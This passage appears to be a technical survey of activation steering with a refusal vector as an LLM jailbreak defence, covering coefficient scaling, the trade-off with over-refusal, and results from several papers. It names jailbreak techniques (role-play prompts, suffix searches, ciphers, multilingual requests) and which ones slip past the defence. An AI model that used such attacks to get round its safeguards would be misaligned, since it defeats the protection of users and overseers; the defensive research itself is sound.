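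Adding the vector at every token pushes towards refusal throughout the reply, so a model that has started to answer a harmful request may still stop partway. It also pushes harmless answers towards refusal, and the risk grows with their length. If each sentence had a 0.5% chance of turning into a refusal, a 100-sentence reply would have a 39% chance of doing so at some point (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), even though a test of only the first token would show almost no problem.

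Reply length in tests matters when the vector is added at every token. Arditi and colleagues let replies run to 512 tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison of four kinds of model stopped replies at 64 tokens, which is only a few sentences.

Bosco and Srinivasan also explain why their classifier makes one decision per prompt instead of one per token. The classifier tends to flag the tokens that follow a flagged prompt too, so checking each of them would keep triggering the addition and make all replies drift towards refusal. Always-on addition has no such feedback, because the vector is added at the same strength whatever the model has written.

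### Why coefficients are not comparable

*PatchBench* selected a coefficient of 2.22 for Qwen 2.5 3B, 550 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.25 for Mistral 7B and 0.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest is 2,200 times the smallest, but this ratio doesn't measure how much harder Gemma is to steer.

Most of the gap probably comes from the size of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker's variance figures imply that activations in Gemma 3 12B vary roughly 630 to 840 times as much as those in Llama 3.1 8B. *PatchBench*'s coefficient for the smaller Gemma 3 model is 1,375 times its coefficient for Llama, so the match is only rough.

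How strongly the vector is added depends on its length as well as its coefficient. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* tunes the coefficient separately for each model because the vector's length varies between models. Shen and colleagues set most of a vector's entries to zero, which also shortens it unless the operator scales it back up.

The notation can also leave the strength unclear. Wang and colleagues restrict the coefficient to between 0 and 1, and they write the vector with the same symbol as in their formula for erasing a direction, which works only if the vector has length 1. If it has length 1 here too, they never move an activation by more than 1 unit. They may instead mean a fraction of the full difference of means, which would be a much larger change in some models.

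### Scaling by the size of the activation

The size of the push relative to the activation is easier to compare. Most models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it, so a push of 1 has a large effect on an activation of length 10 and hardly any effect on one of length 10,000. An operator can choose a fraction c and set

α = c × (average length of the activations) / (length of the vector)

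In an example with invented numbers, activations have an average length of 10 in model A and 8,000 in model B, and the refusal vector has length 1 in both. With c = 0.08, the coefficient is 0.8 for A and 640 for B. If the vector for A were a difference of means with length 4, a coefficient of 0.2 would change the activations by the same amount.

If the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, a coefficient of 0.8 turns A's activation by about 5 degrees. Using B's coefficient of 640 in A would turn it by 89 degrees, leaving almost nothing of the original direction. Using 0.8 in B would turn B's activation by less than a hundredth of a degree.

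Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so the average length has to come from the layer where the operator adds the vector. The same fraction can also have different effects at different places. In RWKV-6, a recurrent model without attention, Bosco and Srinivasan pushed the activations at two places by the same fraction of their length there. Pushing the residual stream left attack success unchanged at 47.5%. Pushing the new contribution to the stream reduced it to 17.5%, while a push of the same size in a random direction gave 82.5%.

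A difference of means has a natural scale, so Arditi and colleagues use a coefficient of 1 in every model and avoid tuning. That is a reasonable starting point, but they chose it to make models refuse harmless requests, and a defender may want a smaller one.

### Tuning the coefficient

Most researchers try several values on a validation set. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a small sweep and kept the strength below the point at which the model's text became incoherent. They found that settings copied from one model did not work on another.

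*PatchBench* used four kinds of validation prompt: harmful prompts that the model had answered, close variants of them, harmless prompts with the same structure, and harmless prompts with the same dangerous words. Its general rule averages the refusal rate on the harmful kinds with the acceptance rate on the harmless kinds, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores only 50%.

For the always-on vector, though, *PatchBench* describes the goal as maximising refusals of harmful prompts without damaging text quality too much. This goal gives no explicit weight to over-refusal. If the final values were chosen this way, they are probably higher than a defender who cares about harmless requests would choose, and the method's side effects would look worse than they have to be.

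The table lists the settings in five of these works.

| Work | Layers | Tokens | Coefficient | How the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | One, 26–78% of the way through | All | 1, with the full difference of means | Layer by first-token scores |
| Wang and colleagues | One | All | Between 0 and 1 | Vector by first-token scores |
| Siu and colleagues | One | All | 1, and up to 3 in some tests | Layer by cosine similarity |
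| *PatchBench* | Middle half | Formula names no position, which suggests all | 0.25, 0.4, 2.22 or 550, depending on the model | Layers by a fixed rule, coefficient on validation prompts |
| Bosco and Srinivasan | Varies by model | Whole reply, but only for flagged prompts | Below the point where text breaks down | Layers and coefficient on held-out prompts |

### Too weak or too strong

If the coefficient is too small, the later layers receive almost the same activation as before and the jailbreak still works. Many tests can also miss a real effect because they use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Raising the probability of a refusing first token from 5% to 40% may then leave every reply unchanged.

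Increasing the coefficient does not always produce more refusals. Siu and colleagues tried values of 1, 2 and 3 on five models that had lost most of their refusals, either because the researchers had removed the refusal direction or other people had fine-tuned them to answer everything. They used a variant of addition that first resets the activation to the harmless average along the refusal direction. A coefficient of 1 reduced attack success by 10–20% with little effect on harmless prompts. However, coefficients of 2 and 3 made Gemma 2 9B answer more harmful requests than it had without steering. One of the fine-tuned Llama models became safer at 1 but returned to roughly its unsteered behaviour at 2.

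Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal may not vary along a straight line in these models, or that the difference of means did not find the right direction. Strong steering may also have made the text incoherent, leading the judge to label some of it harmful.

Bosco and Srinivasan saw this happen when they tested Lee and colleagues' conditional method on Falcon-Mamba. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, put the attack success rate under prefix injection at 100%, but only 10.5% of those replies passed a coherence check. Most of the others were repetitive text that neither refused nor gave usable help.

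The error can also make a defence look better than it is if the judge labels gibberish safe. *PatchBench* counts any reply to a harmless prompt as a success unless its classifier labels it a refusal, so a meaningless reply could count. Its separate test of general knowledge should reveal broad damage of this kind, but not which harmless prompts received nonsense.

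## Why does the same vector stop jailbreaks and refuse harmless requests?

Many jailbreaks work at least partly by keeping the model's activations low along the refusal direction. Adding the refusal vector raises them, so the model refuses again. But activations along this direction are also low for harmless requests, and the vector raises those by the same amount. The more a jailbreak makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one along this direction, the more harmless requests the model will refuse when the vector is strong enough to stop the jailbreak.

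### Jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared four attacks on three chat models. They started with 400 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. One attack searches for a suffix using the model's gradients, one evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, one has another language model rewrite the request, and one uses templates that people wrote by hand. For each attack, the researchers kept the requests on which it succeeded and computed

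shift = average activation with the attack − average activation without it

In all three models, the shifts from all four attacks pointed broadly opposite to the refusal vector at every layer except the earliest. The cosine similarity was well above a chance baseline, which the researchers computed from random splits of the prompts.

They then tested whether this weakening is what makes the jailbreaks work. While the model processed each successful jailbreak, they replaced the activation's component along the refusal direction:

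h′ = h − (r·h)r + m r

Here m is the average score, r·h, of the same requests without the attack. This "restoration" disabled essentially all the attacks, and the researchers saw no loss of text quality.

The restoration experiment is probably the best evidence for the defence, but restoration is not the same as always-on addition. Restoration sets a prompt's score to m, however low it was before, whereas always-on addition raises every score by a fixed amount. Yu and colleagues also restored the component only on successful jailbreaks. Restoring it on a request for a banana bread recipe would give that request the score of a typical harmful one. The experiment shows that the lost component matters, but not that adding a fixed amount to every prompt can replace it without affecting harmless requests.

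In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction drops markedly on jailbreak prompts. They then fine-tuned models to refuse while randomly erasing the refusal direction at some layers and tokens, which reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. The training also included harmful replies that the model had to break off, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that jailbreaks work by suppressing the direction.

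*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested six jailbreaks on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench. All six reduced the average cosine similarity between activations and the refusal direction, by up to 83%.

Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure of the signal because it divides the score by the length of the activation:

cos(h, r) = r·h / ‖h‖

An activation with a score of 3 and a length of 10 has a similarity of 0.3. If a jailbreak lengthens it to 15 by adding unrelated content, the similarity falls to 0.2 although the score is still 3. The lower similarity may affect the model, since later layers rescale activations before processing them. But we can't work out from it how large a vector an operator would need to add.

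### Suppression is not the whole explanation

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak weakens the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeds, as we would expect to see if weakening the signal were all that a jailbreak did. They computed a harmfulness vector by pairing each harmful question with a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words, then measured how much successful jailbreaks reduced an activation's similarity to that vector.

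Similarity fell for most of the models. Disguising the request as a poem was among the jailbreaks that reduced similarity most, but it succeeded only 33% of the time against Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak called "evil confidant" reduced similarity less in Qwen 1.5 14B, yet succeeded 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that a model may detect the harm without refusing, or that its training to follow instructions may take precedence.

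They also tested whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism. For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the change in activation it caused, as Yu and colleagues did. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" at every token while the model processed successful jailbreaks, mostly of other types. In the four models easiest to jailbreak, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and the vector. A random vector of the same length reduced it to between 57% and 71%, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the model.

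The researchers then removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors and repeated the test. In Vicuna 13B, an average of 48% of the jailbreaks now succeeded, up from 2%, so nearly half of the protective effect depended on harmfulness. In MPT 7B, the average rose only from 5% to 7%, so the protection came almost entirely from something else. A refusal vector may therefore oppose a large part of what a jailbreak does in one model and very little in another.

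### A fixed trade-off in an idealised model

A simplified model with invented numbers can illustrate why restoring the signal also makes the chat model refuse some harmless requests. Suppose that each prompt has a single score along the refusal direction, and that the chat model refuses whenever the score is above 3. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 1.5 for jailbroken harmful prompts.

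| Amount added to every score | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbroken prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 99.4% |

Adding 2 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 3 to 1. It never changes the order of the scores, so a harmless prompt that scored higher than a jailbroken one still does. The operator can choose any row of the table, or a point between rows, but can't refuse 93.3% of jailbroken prompts without also refusing half the harmless ones. If H is the share of harmless prompts refused and J the share of jailbroken prompts refused, then every possible setting satisfies

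J = Φ(Φ⁻¹(H) + d)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and d is the gap between the two means, here 1.5. The amount added does not appear in this equation. It determines the position on the curve, and d determines the curve.

If an operator lets the model refuse 1% of harmless prompts, the model would refuse 75% of jailbroken prompts with a gap of 3, 20% with a gap of 1.5, and 1% with no gap.

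Strong suppression is therefore an argument both for and against the defence. If plain harmful prompts had a mean of 6, the model would refuse 99.9% of them, and a jailbreak that reduced the mean to 1.5 would remove three quarters of the signal. The refusal vector can replace what the jailbreak removed, but the closer the jailbreak brings the score to 0, the larger the vector must be and the more harmless prompts it also pushes over the threshold.

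Harmless prompts don't all have the same distribution either. If harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones had a mean of 1, adding 2 would make the model refuse half of them, compared with 15.9% of ordinary harmless prompts.

### Does the choice of direction change the trade-off?

One might hope to escape the curve by choosing a better direction. The idealisation suggests that this wouldn't help much. Suppose the model refuses when w·h is above a threshold t, where w is a fixed vector that describes how the rest of the model responds. After an operator adds αv, the condition becomes

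w·h + α(w·v) > t

The vector v affects refusals only through w·v. If w·v is 1 for one vector and 0.5 for another, the second needs twice the coefficient to produce exactly the same refusals. Any vector with a positive w·v therefore moves the model along the same curve.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed 11 refusal directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, cosine similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The researchers added each direction in turn and tested the model on 200 prompts, half of which it should have refused.

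At the strength used for the main comparison, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B model behaved similarly with most directions. The researchers conclude that the directions act as a single control knob and differ mainly in the kind of refusal they produce. For example, Gemma cited its own limitations when refusing with the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, and mostly cited safety or ethics with the direction from requests about crime.

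However, it is hard to compare trade-offs when the model refuses nearly everything, so the weaker settings are more informative. With an added vector of length 10, all 11 directions gave similar results in Gemma, which refused 89–97% of the prompts it should refuse and 20–29% of the harmless ones. At length 30, the results varied more. Two directions each made the model refuse 95% of the prompts it should refuse, but with one it also refused 38% of harmless prompts, and with the other 65%. The trade-offs therefore differed more than the main comparison suggests.

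In the same sweep, d fell as Gemma was steered more strongly, whereas the idealisation predicts that it stays constant. For the direction from WildGuardMix, a set of safety prompts, the refusal rates were 95% and 25% at length 10, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations, and 97% and 59% at length 30, a gap of 1.7. The gap shrank for all 11 directions, although the tests used the same prompts and so aren't independent.

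There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The paper reports that the model refused 50% of the harmless prompts without steering, because the researchers deliberately included many that it refused. Adding a refusal vector should not have halved that rate, so the sweep may have used a different set-up. The prompts also came from general refusal benchmarks, so the test provides little evidence about jailbreaks in particular.

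Changing where the researchers added the vector didn't help much. They tried three layers. They also tried adding it to the prompt, the reply or both, and at every token, every second token or every third. These changes affected the strength needed, but they hardly changed the trade-off between stopping jailbreaks and refusing harmless requests. The researchers ran this test with directions they built from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation down into a small number of active features.

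The autoencoder's features also suggest a reason why such different directions act alike. For each of the 11 kinds of request, the researchers ranked the features at each of three layers in Gemma by how well they separated refused prompts from answered ones. About 880 of the top 1,000 features were common to all 11 lists. Some of this overlap arises because most of the lists used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison.

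### Moving along the curve in the other direction

If the trade-off is real, steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests should make it easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five steering methods, including difference of means, to make the models answer more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests, alone and combined with 25 jailbreak prompts.

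With the difference of means, Llama 3.1 8B answered 92% of the look-alikes, up from 84%. The share of safe replies fell from 97% to 93% on plain harmful requests and from 55% to 27% on jailbreaks. Safety on jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points across all 20 combinations of model and method.

The idealisation produces the same pattern. If the operator adds 1 instead of 2, refusals of harmless prompts fall from the table's 15.9% to 2.3%, and refusals of jailbroken prompts fall from 69.1% to 30.9%. Plain harmful prompts, with a mean of 6, are so far above the threshold that the model still refuses practically all of them. A test that used only plain harmful prompts would therefore miss the drop in refusals of jailbroken prompts.

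One of the five methods tries to avoid the problem by making the steering direction perpendicular to a direction for true refusals, but it still reduced safety on jailbreaks by 9 to 25 points. Goyal and Daumé attribute the pattern to overlapping activations. When they plotted the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B in two dimensions, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that exists in other dimensions, so it wouldn't prove this explanation alone, but the models' behaviour is consistent with it.

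These experiments pushed the models towards answering, and a strong push towards refusal might have different effects. They are still good evidence that over-refusal and resistance to jailbreaks are linked in models of this size.

### How the added vector acts inside the model

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes, and a value, which is the information the head copies from it. For one head, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on and a fixed matrix W that turns activations into copied information, the output is

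Σ aⱼ W hⱼ

If an operator adds αv at every token, the output becomes

Σ aⱼ W(hⱼ + αv) = Σ aⱼ W hⱼ + αWv

because the weights add up to 1. If the weights stay the same, the head's output changes by αWv whatever the prompt contains and whichever tokens the head draws on. A real model rescales each activation first, so the size of this extra term varies between prompts, but its direction doesn't.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* derives a version of this result and tests how much it matters in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. With normal steering, the models refused 97–100% of ordinary harmless instructions. The researchers then replaced parts of the steered computation with the same parts from a run without the vector.

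With the attention weights frozen as they were without steering, the models still refused 86–97% of the harmless instructions. With the value vectors frozen instead, they refused only 1–51%. Removing only the direct term αWv left refusal at 11–81%, and removing the refusal vector's direct effect on the MLPs left it at 38–71%. Averaged over these tests and similar ones that steered the models to answer harmful requests, freezing the weights reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83%, while freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64%.

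The vector mostly changes what the attention heads copy and has little effect on which tokens they copy from. This helps explain the over-refusal, because the vector adds much the same content to the computation on every request, harmless or not, rather than directing more attention to dangerous words. When the researchers projected that content onto the vocabulary, they found that one head in Gemma promotes words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", while others promote words related to harm.

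They also found that about 10% of the connections between the model's components were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. In the two smaller models, they compared the difference-of-means vector with two vectors they had trained in different ways. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. This agrees with the finding that quite different refusal directions produce similar behaviour. They did not test jailbreak prompts, and the vector might act differently when a jailbreak has already changed the activations.

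### Where the idealisation fails

**Later layers are not linear.** The order of the scores stays fixed only at the layer where the operator adds the vector. Suppose an activation has score s along the refusal direction and its remaining part has length q. After the model rescales the activation to length 1, the score becomes

s / √(s² + q²)

A jailbroken prompt with s = 2 and q = 4 has a rescaled score of 0.45, higher than the 0.24 of a harmless prompt with s = 0.5 and q = 2. Adding 3 to both values of s changes the rescaled scores to 0.78 and 0.87, so the harmless prompt now ranks higher. If the two prompts had each other's values of s and q, the same addition would move the jailbroken prompt above the harmless one. The MLPs are also nonlinear, and much of the steering effect passes through them. The trade-off can therefore be better or worse than the fixed curve, and only a test on the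 model can show which.

**Prompts respond unequally.** The idealisation assumes that every prompt's score rises by the full amount added. If jailbroken prompts responded only 80% as strongly as harmless ones, adding 2 would make the model refuse 54% of them instead of 69%, while it refused just as many harmless requests. If they responded 120% as strongly, it would refuse 82%. The gap shrinks in Gemma, as it would if harmless prompts responded more strongly, although a nonlinear effect could produce the same numbers.

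A model's response may also change as it writes. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that chain of thought, the reasoning text some models write before answering, disrupts simple steering of refusal. A single score for each prompt poorly describes a model whose internal state changes over a long stretch of reasoning.

**Refusal has more than one dimension.** Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction was enough both to cause refusal when added and to prevent it when removed. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) used gradients to search for refusal directions and found several independent ones, as well as cones of directions that control refusal. The paper adds that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because changing one can alter the effect of the other. For example, later layers could compute one signal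 partly from the other.

Coalson and Hong accept that refusal involves several directions, but they found that removing just one still sharply raised attack success in four models. They call this design "fail-open" because the model answers when it loses one part of its safety mechanism. To fix this, they find a refusal direction, erase it, retrain the model to refuse without it, and repeat. Across six attacks, the resulting models had an average attack success rate of 1.6%. An ordinary model lacks these back-up directions, so it makes sense that restoring one direction would stop many jailbreaks.

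*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests that a broader mechanism produces refusals that aren't about safety. The researchers erased single directions and counted how many refusals disappeared on a set of requests that included incomplete and impossible ones. Erasing any one of these directions removed at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while erasing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of request removed 81%. The choice of direction apparently matters less when adding a vector than when removing one, since many directions can trigger a refusal but few can prevent every kind.

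The extra dimensions also contain information that a fixed vector doesn't use. In the same paper, the direction separating harmless prompts that Gemma wrongly refused from those it answered was almost perpendicular to the main refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Another direction consistently separated refused harmful prompts from refused harmless ones. Ball and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Zou and colleagues that Vicuna's activations still differed between harmful and harmless instructions during jailbreak attempts. Conditional steering can use signals like these, so the fixed curve limits always-on addition but not necessarily every defence that uses a refusal vector.

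## How far does jailbreak success fall?

In published tests, adding a fixed refusal vector has stopped anywhere from almost no jailbreaks to nearly all of them. Part of this variation comes from how strongly the vector is added, and much of the rest comes from the choice of model and jailbreaks. Several papers report the share of attacks blocked, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

### Jailbreak Antidote

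Shen and colleagues tested the widest range of models. They combined 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, with ten jailbreaks. Five were prompts that users had shared online, such as "developer mode". These mostly tell the model to play a character without rules. Two put the request in the past or future tense. Three came from automated searches: a gradient search for a suffix (GCG), a language model that keeps rewriting the request (PAIR), and a random search over prompts. The researchers added their vector, the sparse principal component described earlier, to every prompt, harmful or not.

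AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, was used to measure how much the vector worsens the model's replies. A judge model compared the steered model's replies with those of the same model without the vector, so a win rate of 50% means the judge found the two equally good.

| Model | Attack success without the vector | Attack success with the vector | AlpacaEval win rate with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
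| Phi-3-mini | 46.8% | 20.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 44.7% | 4.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6% | 0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8% |

The vector stopped nearly every attack on the two Llama 3 models and most attacks on the two Qwen 2 models. It stopped about half of the attacks that had worked on Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B, and two-fifths of those that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B.

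The paper also gives results for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 1.5 7B, but the two rows match in 15 of their 16 figures, including those for six other defences. Two models from different companies are very unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other, and it is unsafe to rely on either.

Shen and colleagues suggest that smaller and older models may encode safety information less well, with Qwen 1.5 7B as their example. In the other seven rows, size explains little. The vector worked about equally well on the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2, while Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the same size, ended up with jailbreak success rates of 0.6% and 22.0%.

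Shen and colleagues also tested a safety prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly. In all seven rows, the attack success rate was lower and the win rate higher with the vector than with the reminder. With Llama 3 8B, for example, the reminder left attack success at 21.1% and lowered the win rate to 39.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, a defence that queries the model with several reworded versions of each prompt reduced attack success to 13.4%, which is lower than the vector achieved, but it also reduced the win rate to 26.6%.

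The vector also helped models that already had extra safety training. In one version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist jailbreaks, the jailbreak success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.4%.

These results may be too favourable. The judge, Llama 3 70B, rated each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak. A reply that gave most of a dangerous procedure and scored 9 would count as blocked. This threshold lowers measured attack success both with and without the vector, but it makes a result close to zero less reassuring.

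The researchers also tried 20 coefficients for each model, within the range where its text stayed coherent. If they picked the best one using the same prompts they report results on, the figures somewhat overstate how well the defence works.

The win rates are less informative than they look. Six of the seven are above 50%, which seems more likely to be due to noise or a quirk of the judge than to the refusal vector improving answers to ordinary instructions. AlpacaEval also wasn't designed to test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model could refuse many of those and still have a win rate near 50%.

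### Always Refuse

Borah and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B, but on many more prompts. They used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak, a dataset of prompts written in the style of real jailbreaks. They compared the vector with a safety prompt containing instructions such as "Remember to act responsibly".

| Measure | No defence | Safety prompt | Refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
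| Attack success | 51.9% | 47.3% | 31.3% |
| Refusal of harmful prompts | 45.1% | 49.9% | 68.6% |
| Refusal of harmless prompts | 5.2% | 6.7% | 7.1% |

The abstract reports a relative drop of about 40% in attack success and a relative rise of about 52% in the refusal rate. In percentage points, attack success fell by 20.6 and the refusal rate rose by 21.5. The refusal rate covers both harmful and harmless prompts, so a very small part of its increase is over-refusal. On the harmful prompts alone, refusals rose by 23.5 points.

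Refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 1.9 percentage points, from 11 to 15 out of 210. The sample is small, so the true rate with the vector could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even so, the vector compares well with the safety prompt, because the model refused only one more harmless prompt with the vector and about 370 more harmful ones.

Borah and colleagues report that the vector worked well when the harmful intent was explicit, as in requests for defamatory fiction. It failed more often on technical subjects, such as chemical mixtures and hypothetical software exploits, where a harmless framing made an answer seem plausible. This is worrying because instructions for mixing chemicals can do more damage than an offensive story. The paper gives no separate rates for the two kinds of request, so the size of the difference is unclear.

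Their main example of success is also debatable. The prompt asks for a novel about a fictional US president with an addiction, and the steered model replies that it cannot write a novel that depicts illegal substances. WildJailbreak labels the prompt harmful, and the unsteered reply describes heroin use in some detail. But so do many published novels, and a novelist would probably consider this over-refusal. Some of the improvement on harmful prompts may be similar over-refusal.

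On the same model, Shen and colleagues measured a fall in jailbreak success from 36.9% to 22.0%. Both teams therefore found that adding a vector cut successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by about two-fifths, even though they used different vectors, jailbreaks and judges.

### Tests by other researchers

Researchers who propose a new defence have some incentive to tune it carefully, so it is useful to see how it performs when others test it. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *AlphaSteer* (Sheng and colleagues) both use Jailbreak Antidote as a baseline for methods that adapt the steering to the input. The *AdaSteer* team is different from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.

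The two papers share three authors and have very similar designs. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B against seven attacks, six of them common to both papers, and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table compares their attack success rates with those of Shen and colleagues, who tested Qwen 2 7B instead of Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Model | Shen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues |
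|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9% to 22.0% | 55.4% to 23.4% | 50.6% to 23.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B or 2.5 7B | 44.7% to 4.5% | 58.6% to 30.4% | 79.4% to 52.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.5% to 21.9% | 69.7% to 58.4% | 75.3% to 70.1% |

The last two columns are averages of the results for individual attacks, because some of the averages printed in the two papers don't match those results. For instance, *AlphaSteer* reports that Jailbreak Antidote blocks 43.9% of attacks on Gemma, but the seven individual results average 29.9%.

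All three papers found that the vector left attack success at 22–23% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma 2 9B, Shen and colleagues found that it halved attack success, but the other two papers found little difference.

The later papers also report a larger loss of helpfulness. The three models' AlpacaEval win rates were 43–47% in *AdaSteer* and 32–47% in *AlphaSteer*. Researchers proposing a rival method have less reason to tune a baseline well, so the true effect may be between their figures and those of Shen and colleagues.

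#### Some attacks barely respond

The vector's effect varies widely between attacks. ReNeLLM hides a harmful request inside a task such as improving a piece of code. In Zhao and colleagues' test on Gemma, the vector reduced this attack's success rate from 73% to 22%. With or without the vector, requests written in a cipher succeeded every time, and requests in other languages succeeded 99% of the time. On Llama, the vector raised the success rate of these multilingual attacks from 33% to 56%, so a fixed vector can help an attacker.

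Zhao and colleagues' main finding about jailbreaks may explain why one coefficient doesn't suit them all. For harmful prompts that the model had answered, they measured each prompt's position along a refusal direction and how strong an addition was needed to make the model refuse. Prompts further towards the answering side needed a stronger addition, and the relationship was almost linear. Different types of jailbreak lay at different positions.

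In the idealised model from the previous section, stopping a jailbreak with a score of 2 would mean refusing about 2% of harmless prompts, compared with about 84% for a jailbreak with a score of −1. An operator who uses one coefficient for every input therefore has to decide which jailbreaks to let through.

#### The same test can give different answers

The two papers report different success rates even for models without a defence. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AIM jailbreak, a fixed prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character, succeeded 8% of the time in *AdaSteer* and 75% in *AlphaSteer*. The GCG suffix attack succeeded 12% and 78% of the time. Both papers used the same model and judge, so the difference must come from details such as the harmful requests, the formatting of the prompts or the instructions to the judge.

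Results for baseline defences vary just as much between papers. *AdaSteer* and *AlphaSteer* both tested the method from *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, which removes a part associated with false refusals from the refusal vector and adds what remains on every input. On Gemma, the AIM jailbreak succeeded against this defence 1% of the time in one paper and 98% in the other. On Qwen, the average attack success rate was 60.0% in *AdaSteer*, slightly higher than without a defence, and 19.7% in *AlphaSteer*.

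These gaps are larger than most of the effects the papers were meant to measure. A single attack success rate for a fixed vector is therefore weak evidence of how the vector would perform elsewhere, even on the same model with the same named attacks. The agreement on Llama 3.1 8B is more convincing because it held despite these differences.

#### More than a lower threshold

Both papers also measured over-refusal on safe questions that sound dangerous, so we can compare their results with the fixed curve from the previous section, which assumes that steering only lowers the threshold for refusing.

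In Zhao and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1 8B, the model failed to answer 5.6% of these safe questions without the vector and 8.6% with it. A gap d of 1.45 standard deviations fits the unsteered model, and with this gap the curve predicts a fall in attack success from 55.4% to 46.7%. Attack success actually fell to 23.4%, so the vector affected jailbreaks considerably more than it affected the safe questions.

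In Sheng and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 9B, adding the vector lowered attack success from 75.3% to 70.1%, but raised the share of safe questions that the model didn't fully answer from 18.0% to 29.2%. For that rise, the curve predicts a larger fall in attack success, to 62.4%. The model would have done better with a lower threshold and no vector.

Jailbreak Antidote did better than the curve in five of the six combinations of paper and model, though in one of the five by only about three points. The comparison is rough because it treats seven kinds of jailbreak as one bell-shaped distribution and assumes that blocked attacks were refused. Still, it gives some reason to think that adding a moderate amount of the vector can work better than general caution, at least on Llama 3.1 8B.

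### A plain vector strong enough to stop everything

Sheng and colleagues also tested the simplest version of the defence, adding their difference-of-means vector to every input with a fixed coefficient. This blocked every attack on Llama and Qwen, and every attack on Gemma except 4% of one type. The blocked attacks included the ciphers that had defeated Jailbreak Antidote.

The table shows what else changed. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous, and GSM8K contains school-level maths problems.

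| Model | Attack success | XSTest questions answered | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6% to 0% | 92.4% to 4.0% | 50% to 10.4% | 81% to 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% to 0% | 97.2% to 71.6% | 50% to 4.5% | 96% to 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% to 0.6% | 82.0% to 6.0% | 50% to 3.5% | 79% to 0% |

Llama and Gemma refused almost all the safe questions, so their refusal of the jailbreaks is unsurprising. Llama still solved most of the maths problems it had solved before, which suggests that its refusals depended at least partly on the subject of the request.

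The steered Qwen model complied with 71.6% of the XSTest questions, so it wasn't refusing everything, but it solved only 1% of the maths problems and almost never matched the unsteered model on ordinary instructions. The most likely explanation is that the coefficient was large enough to damage the model's replies. If the judge counted damaged replies as blocked attacks, the 100% figure overstates how well the model recognised attacks.

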